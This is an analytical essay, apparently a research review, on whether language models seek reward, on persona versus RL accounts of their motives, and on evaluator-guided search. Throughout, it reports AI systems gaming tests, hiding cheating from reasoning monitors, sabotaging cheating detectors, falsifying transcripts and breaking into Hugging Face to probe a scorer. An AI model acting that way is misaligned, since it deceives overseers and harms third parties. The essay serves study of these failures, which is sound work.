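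| The AI doesn't plan ahead | It happens to bully the user a little, gets rewarded, and gradually does it more | It happens to alter its reward a little, gets rewarded, and gradually does it more |

Turner's essay is mainly about the right-hand column. A language model that reasons about its tests and then stores the expected answers is in the top-left cell, and it can do serious harm without caring about reward.

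### Testing what the model is after

It is hard to tell from a model's behavior whether it wants reward, because different motives can lead to the same behavior in training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, points out in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) that the same argument supports rival theories of what an AI wants. An AI that wants reward, one with many situation-dependent habits, and one with some unrelated long-term goal could all act in ways that training favors.

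Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the motives by changing what a model believes about its grader. They train it on invented documents that describe what the grader rewards, then compare its behavior under opposite descriptions. In one test, the model can finish its task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A late training version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty.

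This is close to the choice in Turner's definition. When the model believed that honesty would score well, it usually gave up the task. A fixed preference for finishing tasks or keeping promises can't explain that. The tendency to side with the grader also generally rose during reinforcement learning. In a separate test, Højmark and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to exploit its graders. Its behavior then shifted toward the grader's supposed preferences by 86% on average, compared with 33% for the unmodified model.

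The models often referred to the grader in their written reasoning, but this is limited evidence that they pursued reward. Turner notes that a model that writes about getting a higher reward might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AIs, or seeking reward as a means to something else. In *Self-dialogue*, an imaginary optimist mentions an experiment in which a language model seemed to be trying to stay harmless instead of scoring well under its future reward function, though an imaginary pessimist disputes that reading. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues is better evidence because it changed o3's belief about what the grader would reward and measured the effect on its behavior. It shows that o3 was sensitive to that belief, but not that it valued reward for its own sake.

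Evidence that models interfere directly with the reward is much weaker. Anthropic trained a version of Claude on a series of increasingly serious kinds of specification gaming, then gave it access to its own reward function. The model tampered with the function in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner reasonably counts this as evidence for his view, but the model was much less capable than current ones.

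The term "reward hacking" is confusing because people use it both for tampering with the reward and for finding unintended ways to pass a test. In 2025, many users who complained that o3 lied and cheated called this reward hacking. Byrnes objected that o3 was already deployed, so there was no reward to hack. It might have cheated successfully during training and kept doing so. Or OpenAI might have trained it on tests that were impossible to cheat on, making it so intent on results that it began to cheat elsewhere. Tests that are harder to cheat on would help in the first case but not in the second.

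Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that handled only the cases in the tests, and attributed this to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. This establishes that the habit came from training, but not that the model was pursuing reward, because a policy that did not represent reward could have learned the same habit.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account of the agents' reasoning. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts.

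OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They worked together on general ways to get a passing score anyway, and about 700 eventually joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by a wish to steal answers.

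The agents had worked out the expected answers within hours. But they believed that a language model would read their transcripts and reject any answer they hadn't found in the intended way, so they began looking for ways to fool it or interfere with the scoring. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. The agents' behavior makes more sense if they wanted the scorer to pass them, since agents that only wanted the answers could have stopped once they had them, and agents that wanted to do the work as intended could have reported that it was impossible.

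This is the most serious case so far of AI agents treating the grading process as something to investigate and change. But it happened during an evaluation rather than training, so it wasn't reward hacking by Byrnes's standard. The agents were pursuing a score that wouldn't have reinforced anything, which fits a learned desire to pass tests at least as well as it fits a desire for reward.

It also isn't clear that each agent cared only about its own score. Some took part in experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, though METR notes that some of these agents already expected the scorer to disqualify them, so they were risking less. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so METR left much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The evidence about the agents' motives is therefore weaker than the evidence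 about their actions.

### Graders that understand words

Byrnes also claims that a reward function written in ordinary code, like the innate circuits in his brain model, can respond only to measurable signs of learned concepts, such as smiles, and not to the concepts themselves. In a reply to a reader of *We need a field of reward function design*, he lists a related difficulty with another approach, building an AI that works out what people want. Someone would have to find which parts of the AI's unlabeled model of the world, if any, correspond to a human or to human values.

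Reward models already avoid some of this by learning from people's ratings. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes calls such signals purely learned and warns that they depend entirely on the learned model's accuracy. Signals directly from the world, such as a person's feedback, are more trustworthy but rare and expensive. He thinks mixing the two might be a good compromise, as when the brain combines a learned prediction of salt with the body's actual need for it.

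Developers now also use language models as graders. In 2022 Anthropic described constitutional AI, a method in which a language model compares answers according to written principles, and its judgments help train another model. Developers write the word "honest" in the instructions, and the grader, unlike a hypothalamus, can apply what it learned about honesty from text. They therefore don't have to locate honesty among billions of numbers.

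For example, a grader might score answers to medical questions by giving 0.5 for correct facts, 0.3 for admitting uncertainty and 0.2 for plain language. A correct and readable answer that sounds too confident gets 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Code couldn't easily detect overconfidence, but a language model can recognize it in many forms, including forms the developers never thought of. If the developers notice answers exploiting a criterion, they can rewrite that criterion the same day, whereas evolution would need many generations to correct an innate drive.

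So a reward function can sometimes refer to the concepts people care about. The model in training probably learned similar concepts from similar text, which also makes Byrnes's worry that an AI might have no concept matching what its programmers reward less serious. But the grader still scores only what it is shown. The model could add "I may be wrong" to every answer and get the 0.3 whether or not it was uncertain.

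Honesty is especially difficult to reward because it depends on whether a speaker believes what they say. Byrnes argues in *Self-dialogue* that if an AI gets a reward for saying something it believes, it will sooner or later say something it only 95% believes and get the same reward, then 90%, and so on. Over time, the AI is rewarded for making the statement whether or not it believes it. A language-model grader that reads only the answer has the same problem, however well it understands honesty, because it is still behaviorist in Byrnes's sense.

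Any errors the grader makes also matter more as the search for high scores becomes more extensive. The simplest search generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are wrong but persuasive, and the grader scores these at 0.95 and all others at 0.9 or less. If the batch contains even one persuasive wrong answer, the search will keep a wrong answer.

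| Answers generated | Chance that the winner is wrong but persuasive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% |

The model that writes these answers has no goal involving the grader, and its weights never change. Searching through its answers is enough to find a wrong one that the grader rates highly. Training has a similar effect, but it makes these persuasive wrong answers more common, so eventually a single attempt is enough. With a better grader, such answers might be one in a million instead of one in a hundred. Finding one would take a much longer search, but it could still happen.

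### Grading the reasoning

Developers could let the grader read the model's written reasoning as well as its answer. This seems close to what Byrnes wants, a reward that depends on what the AI is thinking. But the written reasoning is also output from the same policy, so training can change it without changing what the model goes on to do.

Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task earns 0.4 on average, a successful cheat earns 1, and the grader subtracts 1 whenever the reasoning mentions cheating. The result depends on whether the model can cheat without writing about it first. The table compares a simple cheat, which always works, with a complicated one, which works only 30% of the time unless the model plans it in writing.

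| What the model does | Simple cheat | Complicated cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1 | 0.3 |

The penalty works when a cheat is too complicated for the model to carry out without writing it down, because honesty then gets the most reward, but when the cheat is simple, the model learns to cheat without mentioning it. The developers may then be worse off than before, because they can no longer find out about the cheating by reading what the model writes. A more capable model can probably do more without writing it down, so the penalty is likely to prevent fewer cheats as models improve.

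Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that they had penalized a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated a good deal but no longer wrote about it. The researchers recommended against strongly penalizing a model's reasoning in this way, so that people could still learn something by reading it.

A model's reasoning may not be candid even if nobody grades it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident expected a grader to read their transcripts, and they put a lot of work into altering them to hide their actions. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it checked for this. The reader they expected apparently didn't exist, so a model's beliefs about who will read its transcript can affect what it writes there, even without any grading.

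## Do a language model's motives come from reward or from imitated text?

Before a language model receives any reward, it learns to imitate a large amount of writing by people who want things. Byrnes thinks the decent behavior of current models comes mostly from this writing, so he exempts them from much of his argument that reinforcement learning produces ruthless agents. He finds it implausible that the chatbots of a few years ago were secretly scheming while behaving well. But he also thinks the exemption weakens as developers add more reinforcement learning.

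### Imitation without wanting

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes calls pretraining the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior", since a network trained on a word in some context becomes more likely to write it there, without any desire to imitate. He argues that brains don't work this way. Listening to a speech makes someone better at predicting sounds, but giving a speech means sending commands to the mouth, and there is no simple way to turn sound predictions into those commands. So people imitate each other only when they want to, he says, and that desire always comes from some innate drive.

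He sees a trace of this in the word "hallucination", which people use when a language model makes up a book title. A pretrained model's output is something like its guess about what it will observe, and "hallucination" is a reasonable word for a false observation, though critics say "confabulation" would be more accurate.

When a model that imitates human text writes something kind, the usual explanation is that a person would have written something kind in that context. People rarely write kind things as the first step of a scheme, so a model imitating them rarely does either.

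Yudkowsky has compared a language model to an actress behind a mask, whose own aims might differ from those of the character she plays. Byrnes thinks this comparison assumes that models predict the way people do. A person can predict something and then decide separately what to do about it, whereas a pretrained model's prediction is its action. He is right that pretraining gives the network no reward to pursue, but that doesn't settle what the network computes to make its prediction.

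Some readers disputed Byrnes's account of people instead. One suggested that babies learn from their culture, without any reward, that hidden objects still exist. Byrnes cited a study in which chicks that had never met another animal behaved as if they knew this. He added that people can't absorb kindness as a default, because everyone knows they could be mean instead. The reader mostly conceded, but still suspected that early imitation affects which social drives people end up with. Another reader raised the theory that the brain only minimizes its prediction errors, even when it moves a hand. Byrnes rejects this theory because people can want things they don't expect and expect things they don't want. If the theory were right, brains would be more like language models than he thinks, but language models would still imitate without reward.

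### Counting bits of selection

To compare the stages of training, Byrnes imagines a prompt that asks for a difficult mathematical proof. He made up the probabilities in the table for illustration. A bit of selection is one doubling of the probability, so the number of bits a stage supplies is

bits = log₂(probability after / probability before)

| Stage completed | Chance of a correct proof | Bits supplied |
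|---|---|---|
| None (random settings) | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| RLHF | 1% | 3.3 |
| RLVR | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, or about 156 doublings. The later stages together multiply it by 300, or about 8 doublings. By this measure, pretraining accounts for 95% of the increase. Byrnes puts its share at 99% in the same essay, so he clearly doesn't mean either figure to be exact.

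The model still needs the last 8 bits to be useful, since hardly anyone would pay for a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Byrnes agrees, but he argues that the later stages of training mostly select among behaviors that pretraining produced and don't build new ones from nothing.

### Evidence from reasoning models

In 2026, after RLVR had become a much larger part of training, Byrnes argued that language models still owed most of their abilities to imitation. One of his reasons is that a reward carries little information. Pretraining checks the model's prediction at every token, but RLVR may give a single score to an answer of 10,000 tokens. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, while 10,000 tokens of ordinary text would supply 10,000 bits if each token supplied one. Byrnes estimates that RLVR could use half the computing power in training and provide only 0.01% of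 the information.

Byrnes also suggested that RLVR would make a similarly small share of the changes to the model's weights. A commenter replied that this doesn't follow, because reinforcing a successful answer changes the probability of every token in it. Another asked why companies would spend so much on something so inefficient. Byrnes answered that RLVR changes the model only slightly but makes it much better at things the companies care about. The only cheaper way to get the same change is to distill a model that has already been through RLVR, which can't put a company ahead of that model.

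Several experiments fit his view. Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after RLVR. Many attempts can reveal an ability that one would miss, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. When the trained model could solve a problem, the original usually could too, given enough attempts. Karan and Du (2025) brought an original model close to the trained one without any training, by repeatedly resampling parts of its answers and favoring versions that the model itself rated as more probable.

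To study what the training adds, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) changed an original model's internal activity so that it would make moves such as backtracking at the points where a reasoning model would. This closed up to 91% of the performance gap between the two models while affecting only 12% of the tokens. They concluded that the original model can already make these moves, and that reinforcement learning mostly teaches it when to use them.

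Liu and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite for some tasks. After unusually long reinforcement learning, their model solved problems that the original model failed however many times it tried. Byrnes isn't convinced that this shows a new ability. If a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, and training raises the chance of getting each one right from 10% to 95%, the chance of solving the whole problem rises from 10⁻²⁰ to 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The original model could already do every step, but nobody could run it often enough to see it solve the whole problem.

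RLVR supplies about 65 bits in this example instead of 5, so the bit count also depends heavily on the task. Byrnes would reply that a network with random weights would have started even further from success on such a long problem, so pretraining would still have contributed more. He also warns that all of these experiments used open models and methods that are now out of date, and says he remains open to the claim by Liu and colleagues.

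Byrnes's weakest evidence is that people can still read the reasoning of reasoning models. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so nothing in RLVR keeps the reasoning readable. If RLVR had completely remade these models, Byrnes would expect their reasoning to look something like random tokens. It is sometimes strange, but most of it is recognizable language.

Commenters pointed out that chess masters and mathematicians also explain new insights in ordinary words. A readable passage can leave out most of what produced the answer. Language may also be an efficient way to reason, so a model would have little reason to stop using it. Byrnes replied that he was only ruling out a total transformation. He said that a teenager in her first number theory class couldn't read the notes she will write decades later as a mathematician, and that no language model has changed that much through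 RLVR. His reply is fair as a point about knowledge, but a person's aims can change completely while their vocabulary stays the same.

### A few bits can choose a character

A commenter made a similar objection to counting bits. Most of what a model learns in pretraining is facts like which pastry a certain bakery is known for, which have nothing to do with safety. The model's goals might take few bits to specify and still matter more than everything else.

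In the proof example, the later stages of training multiplied the chance of a correct proof by 300. If a pretrained model would play a ruthless schemer in 0.3% of conversations, training that multiplied this chance by 300 would raise it to 90%, with the same 8 bits of selection. The schemer's vocabulary, knowledge of people and idea of a good scheme would still come from imitated text.

Byrnes answered that pretraining has some bearing on goals too. A pretrained model may well continue "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat. He said this isn't quite a goal but can become one when the model has tools. If the model controlled the heating, the same expectation might lead it to turn up the thermostat. He called the rest of the commenter's position very reasonable. So even on his account, the bit count is evidence about where a model's abilities come from, but it can't rule out that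 a small amount of reinforcement learning has changed what the model does with them.

### How niceness could wear away

Byrnes expects reinforcement learning to make this kind of change and illustrates it with three pie charts. They divide a model's behavior into niceness that lasts, niceness that would turn into betrayal given the opportunity, and everything else, such as rambling or bad temper. His charts have no numbers, so the numbers below are invented.

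| After | Stays nice | Nice until it can betray | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 57% | 3% | 40% |
| RLHF | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| A lot of RLVR | 83% | 17% | 0% |

Pretraining starts the model off well, because most people who are nice in text stay nice. RLHF then removes rambling and bad temper. But raters can't tell lasting niceness from the treacherous kind, so both grow, and lasting niceness remains 19 times as common. RLVR rewards success by whatever means, which Byrnes expects to favor treachery. In the table, RLVR quadruples the ratio of treacherous to lasting niceness.

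Byrnes describes this as an exchange rate, in which developers give up some of the model's niceness for competence. They could give up less by fixing tests that reward cheating. A commenter observed that Claude 4 cheated much less than Claude 3.7 after Anthropic worked on the problem. Byrnes agreed that there is room for improvement, but he doubts that developers can avoid the loss entirely. He also thinks they can train away obvious cheating like any other obvious fault, so a decline in cheating is little evidence about schemes that a model would reveal only once.

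The dilution should also change how models misbehave. According to Byrnes, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and threatened users in 2023, had been through no reinforcement learning. It misbehaved in a very human way. He thinks newer models more often misbehave by pursuing a result ruthlessly, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face to find out about their scorer fit this description. He doesn't know how quickly models lose their niceness. But if they still rely mostly on imitation and a comparatively small amount of RLVR already causes such trouble, he considers that a bad sign for models that will get more of it.

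### The assistant as a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose instead that a language model learns to simulate many characters from text during pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a user is talking to something like a character in a story that the language model is writing. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter presentation of the idea, adds that a pretrained model can already play a rough version of the Assistant, and that the Assistant is still based on human-like characters after training.

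Byrnes would agree that the model's niceness came from imitated text. The two accounts differ over what a reward does to that niceness. If Marks and colleagues are right, rewarding an answer also makes the model more likely to play the kind of character who would give that answer. Rewarding cheating would then be dangerous largely because a character who cheats would probably behave badly in other ways too.

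The best-known evidence for this is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained security holes the user hadn't asked for or been told about. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, for example saying that AIs should enslave people. The effect disappeared when the code in the training examples was equally insecure but the user had asked for it to use in a computer security class, since a helpful teacher might have written that code.

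Supervised fine-tuning caused all of this, so a model can acquire something like bad motives without any reward. Researchers at OpenAI later looked inside models with emergent misalignment and found a direction in their activity that largely controlled the misalignment. In ordinary text, this direction was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. The researchers also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers.

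### When cheating spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic tested whether the kind of reinforcement learning it uses could have this effect. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in extra training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew allowed such cheating.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, and around the same time it began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. It also reasoned about harmful goals and cooperated with imaginary criminals. RLHF with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

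Both accounts can explain some of this. An AI that wanted reward would have a reason to weaken a cheating detector, as Byrnes would expect, but would gain nothing by helping criminals. Helping them looks more like imitating a character who has turned bad. The failure of RLHF fits Byrnes's pie charts, which show raters removing the bad behavior they can see and leaving the rest. Because the researchers chose tasks they knew were flawed and supplied the information about cheating, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

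The most useful result came from inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction to the training prompt that requests or permits the unwanted behavior, then leave it out when they use the model. Anthropic's researchers told the model during training that cheating on the tests was acceptable. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

The reward function was the same in both cases and the model cheated successfully in both, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. The persona account explains it easily, because someone who cheats with permission isn't being dishonest. Byrnes mentions inoculation prompting as one way to limit the damage from RLVR, so he doesn't regard it as a refutation. But the difference suggests that the exchange rate depends heavily on what the model has been told about its task, which his pie charts leave out.

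Inoculation doesn't necessarily remove the bad behavior. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues studied three remedies: inoculation, mixing harmless examples into the training data, and training on harmless examples afterward. All three made models look better under standard tests, but each could leave some misalignment that came back when a prompt contained the right cues. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt is more likely to bring the behavior back if it puts the model into an internal state similar to the one the inoculation prompt produced. Similarity between the prompts' texts predicted this less well.

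A model might therefore learn to behave badly when it has permission without behaving any better otherwise. The measured benefit could also come partly from differences between the training and test prompts, as Riché and a coauthor argued in February 2026. If so, an inoculated model could behave much worse than its test results suggest when everyday prompts resemble the training prompts.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes how developers can also try to inoculate a model earlier, between pretraining and fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on risky advice, one of the inoculated models had a misalignment rate of 0.21 on similar questions, compared with 0.49 for a model without inoculation. On other questions, the rates were 0.17 and 0.41. Inoculation prompting did better on the similar questions and about as well on the others, so neither method has eliminated the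 misalignment.

### Telling the two accounts apart

| Test | If RLVR wears niceness away | If training selects a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the same cheating, but with permission | About as much misalignment, because the reward is the same | Much less misalignment |
| Add more RLVR on tasks with no loopholes | Scheming still grows, perhaps slowly | Little change, unless the tasks suggest a ruthless character |
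| Look at what the misbehavior achieves | It helps the model get results | It fits a bad character, even if it achieves nothing |
| Add text about trustworthy AIs | A benefit that more RLVR erodes | A benefit that lasts as long as the model stays in character |

The inoculation results favor the persona account on the first test. The evidence on the third test is mixed, since the cheating model helped criminals for no reward, while the agents in the Hugging Face incident were trying to influence a score. Anthropic has begun to work on the last test. Its researchers had a model write stories in which AIs follow Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. They hoped these stories would counteract the less friendly AIs in science fiction.

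Developers' system cards for new models offer some evidence on the second test, but it is hard to interpret. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the model was its best-aligned so far by nearly every measure it had. This would be surprising if more RLVR always made behavior visibly worse. But Anthropic also changes its alignment training between models, so the card can't isolate the effect of RLVR. And the treacherous behavior in Byrnes's charts by definition looks nice in a test. Anthropic also reported in the card that earlier versions of the model had occasionally taken actions they seemed to know were forbidden and then tried to hide them. It judged that the model probably posed a greater alignment risk than any it had released before, because more capable models get harder tasks and more freedom.

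The two accounts could also describe the same decline. In a debate about personas on the forum LessWrong, one writer suggested that relentless reasoning toward a goal resembles the behavior of the paperclip maximizer, a well-known imaginary AI that destroys everything to make paperclips. By rewarding such reasoning, RLVR might make the model more likely to play that character. The model would gradually become less nice, as Byrnes expects, but because training had selected a different persona. If so, developers might prevent the decline by writing more stories about AIs that reason just as relentlessly on people's behalf.

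Another writer thought that personas would matter less as models improved. Suppose a model usually reasons about as well as a very clever person but sometimes does better by chance. RLVR reinforces the better attempts. The parts of the network that learned to imitate people are less useful for predicting these attempts, because nobody that clever wrote any of the training text. Training would therefore build up other parts, and the persona could lose its influence over the model's behavior. The first writer replied that these other parts would mostly contain skills for particular subjects, which don't give a model goals of its own. It is unclear how much a real superintelligence could learn from imitating the kind ones in fiction, since people of ordinary intelligence wrote them.

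A post about *the persona selection model* lists as open questions how far models will remain persona-like as reinforcement learning increases and how anyone would notice if they stopped. Researchers could start by giving several copies of one pretrained model increasing amounts of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), on tasks that offer no way to cheat, then putting each copy in situations where it would gain by betraying people. If the copies with more RLVR betrayed people more often, and their reasoning and internal activity showed no sign of a villainous character, the result would be hard to explain by persona selection.

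## Giving a language model explicit assessors

No part of a language model described so far does everything that the valence assessor does in Byrnes's brain model. But developers could add an evaluator to the system to choose among the model's thoughts as the model works. *Brain-inspired LLM alignment*, a short essay that starts from Byrnes's model, proposes one such design but reports no test of it.

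### One sentence at a time

In this design, a thought is about a sentence of text. The thought generator is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Besides its usual output, which predicts the next token, it has several extra outputs called heads, which serve as the thought assessors. Each head turns the network's internal activity into a score for one quality, such as honesty. The simplest kind would use the valence formula given earlier, with separate learned weights for each quality. A short function written by a person replaces the steering subsystem. The system then repeats these steps:

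1. The transformer reads the context, which contains its earlier thoughts, the user's messages, and its past actions and their results.
2. It writes several possible next thoughts.
3. The heads score each thought, and the function combines the scores into one valence.
4. If the highest valence is positive, that thought joins the context and the system drops the others.
5. If the valence is very high and the thought would start an action, such as sending a message, the system carries out the action and records the result.

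The essay describes only the normal case, so it doesn't settle what happens when every thought has a negative valence.

These heads would meet two of the conditions for an assessor by design, because they score options and the scores determine the choice. Retraining a head would change which thoughts the system selects, but not which thoughts the transformer generates. Unlike the brain's steering subsystem, the function has no sensory input of its own and sends no corrections while the system is in use.

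To train the assessors, an AI would label text according to written descriptions of good character, much as in constitutional AI. The labels might help with Byrnes's first-person problem, his worry that labels on an AI's own behavior couldn't distinguish lying from getting caught. The labeler could read the thought that came before the lie, provided the system had written it down honestly.

The essay argues that this training has to begin early in pretraining, because fine-tuning can't reliably keep a finished model in one character. It notes that people still regularly persuade models to break their rules. This is a weakness of fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that earlier training would fix the problem. The essay also acknowledges that this part of the plan is the furthest from current research.

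### Three ways to write a cover letter

Suppose a woman with one year of programming experience asks for a cover letter for a job that requires three years. The transformer proposes three thoughts, and the heads score each one from 0 to 1. The scores are invented.

| Thought | Honesty | Helpfulness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim three years of experience | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Give the real figure and describe her best project | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
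| Tell her to look for another job | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The developers' function multiplies each score by a weight:

valence = a × honesty + b × helpfulness − c × harm

With equal weights, the system writes the honest letter. Other weights lead to either of the other thoughts.

| Weights (a, b, c) | Claim three years | Real figure | Another job | Thought kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | Real figure |
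| 1, 4, 1 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 1.4 | Claim three years |
| 1, 1, 10 | −2.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 | Another job |

The developers could also use Byrnes's rule of rejecting any thought that scores below a minimum. If they required an honesty score of at least 0.5, the rule would reject the false claim whatever the weights were.

The design is attractive because it would make errors like this one easier to locate and fix. If a developer found the false claim in the system's records, its honesty score of 0.1 would show that the head had worked and the weights were wrong, whereas a score of 0.9 would show that the fault was in the head. If the weights were wrong, the developer could change them, and the change would affect the next thought without any retraining. Developers could even try Byrnes's plan for mediocre alignment by adding a head for human flourishing and giving it by far the largest weight.

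### Evaluators that researchers have tested

Researchers have tested simpler systems, usually with a single score for success instead of separate scores for honesty or harm. In an early example, *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) kept the PPO critic that developers normally discard after training. Before choosing each token, their system tried several continuations, used the critic to score the unfinished text, and looked further ahead where the scores were good. It then usually chose the token it had explored most.

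In one task, the system had to continue a negative passage in a positive way. After "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one", the policy alone favored "bad", while the search chose "person" and continued to a positive ending. On a chatbot task, the average reward was 1.72 for the policy alone and 1.75 with the search, but it fell to 0.89 without lookahead, when the critic scored only the next token.

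Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a critic specifically for use at run time. They cut off solutions to math problems at random points, had a small model finish them, and trained the critic to predict from the unfinished text whether the result would be correct. A reasoning model then wrote its solutions in blocks of 4,096 tokens. After each block, the system kept the half of the unfinished solutions that the critic rated higher and wrote two continuations of each. At the end, the system chose the answer by a vote among the remaining solutions, weighted by the critic's ratings.

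A step-level reward model judges each step of the reasoning rather than estimating whether an answer will succeed. The survey *Trust but Verify!* (2025) contrasts such models with outcome reward models, which score only the final answer. In *PRISM* (2026), a language model marks each step +1, 0 or −1, and any step that depends on a wrong one also gets −1. *Co-FactChecker* (2026) describes a fact-checking system that comes closer to having separate assessors. Its developers wrote several criteria, such as that a step must not speculate beyond the evidence, and a reward model used them to guide a search through possible steps.

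Xu and colleagues used the "dopamine neurons" they had identified inside language models to guide math solutions. Their system wrote four versions of each paragraph of a solution and kept the one for which a probe of these neurons predicted the most progress. The probe, which reads the network's activity, is much like an extra head, except that the researchers trained it after the network was finished.

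The evaluator can also be a separate language model. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had one model propose four or eight actions at each turn of a command-line task. Another model compared them and picked one, and the agent carried out only that action. Choosing before acting matters when an agent works on somebody's own computer, because it can't try every proposed action there and then undo the ones it rejects.

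| System | What it chooses | Without the evaluator | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Next token, for positive text | 52% | 87% |
| Wang and colleagues | Block of a math solution | 39.7% (majority vote) | 45.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | Paragraph of a math solution | 66.1% (random choice) | 72.3% |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Next action on a computer | 47% and 73% (two agents) | 5–10% better |

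Some of these gains may be smaller than they look. When Wang and colleagues guided a larger model (14 billion parameters), accuracy rose only from 59.6% to 61.0%. Xu and colleagues trained and tested their probe on the same collection of problems and used the layer that worked best. Bhandari and colleagues' selectors could solve 82% and 88% of the tasks themselves, so the agents may have benefited partly from a more capable model's judgment.

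Still, the results show that an evaluator can change what a finished model does without changing its weights. These measurements support one claimed benefit of explicit assessors, a place to intervene. They give much less support to the other, a readable score. Even if a head can accurately predict whether a math answer is correct, a head for honesty might not be accurate, and people might not be able to understand a system's motives by reading its scores.

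An evaluator can give feedback instead of choosing between options. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), a critic reads a coding agent's work every 5 or 10 steps and adds written feedback to its context. People can read this feedback more easily than a score, but the agent can ignore it.

### Searching for the assessor's mistakes

Suppose the woman in the example started programming in December 2024 and is applying in January 2026. The transformer could propose writing that she has programmed in three calendar years, which is true but misleading. If the honesty head learned mostly from plain lies, it might score this thought 0.8, with 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harm. At equal weights, the thought's valence is 1.6, which is higher than the honest letter's, and it passes the minimum for honesty. A careful person might have scored its honesty at 0.3, which would have lowered the valence to 1.1.

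As with the persuasive wrong answers discussed earlier, a longer search is more likely to find a thought like this. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the assessor often overrates the top-scoring thought.

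A simple model shows why comparing more thoughts can help at first and then do harm. Suppose the assessor ranks thoughts correctly, from a quality of 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, except that the top 1% by score are actually worthless. If the system keeps the best-scoring of N thoughts, the average quality of the winner is

N/(N + 1) × 0.99^(N + 1)

| Thoughts compared | Average quality of the winner |
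|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.36 |
| 512 | Less than 0.01 |

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the average true quality can change direction at most once as N grows. With a good assessor, it may keep rising. If it rises and then falls, developers can stop at the peak, but to find the peak they have to know the true quality of some sample answers. For math problems they can look up the answers, but for honesty somebody would have to determine which thoughts were honest.

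Developers could also choose among the thoughts at random, giving higher-scoring thoughts a better chance. This reduces the damage from an overrated thought, but it sometimes selects one that the assessor correctly rated as worse. One standard formula makes each thought's probability proportional to e raised to its valence. Under that formula, the false claim of three years' experience would be chosen 22% of the time at equal weights.

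In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured the decline in accuracy when a small language model wrote up to 512 answers to each question and a reward model picked the one it scored highest. On grade-school math, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On a harder set of reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

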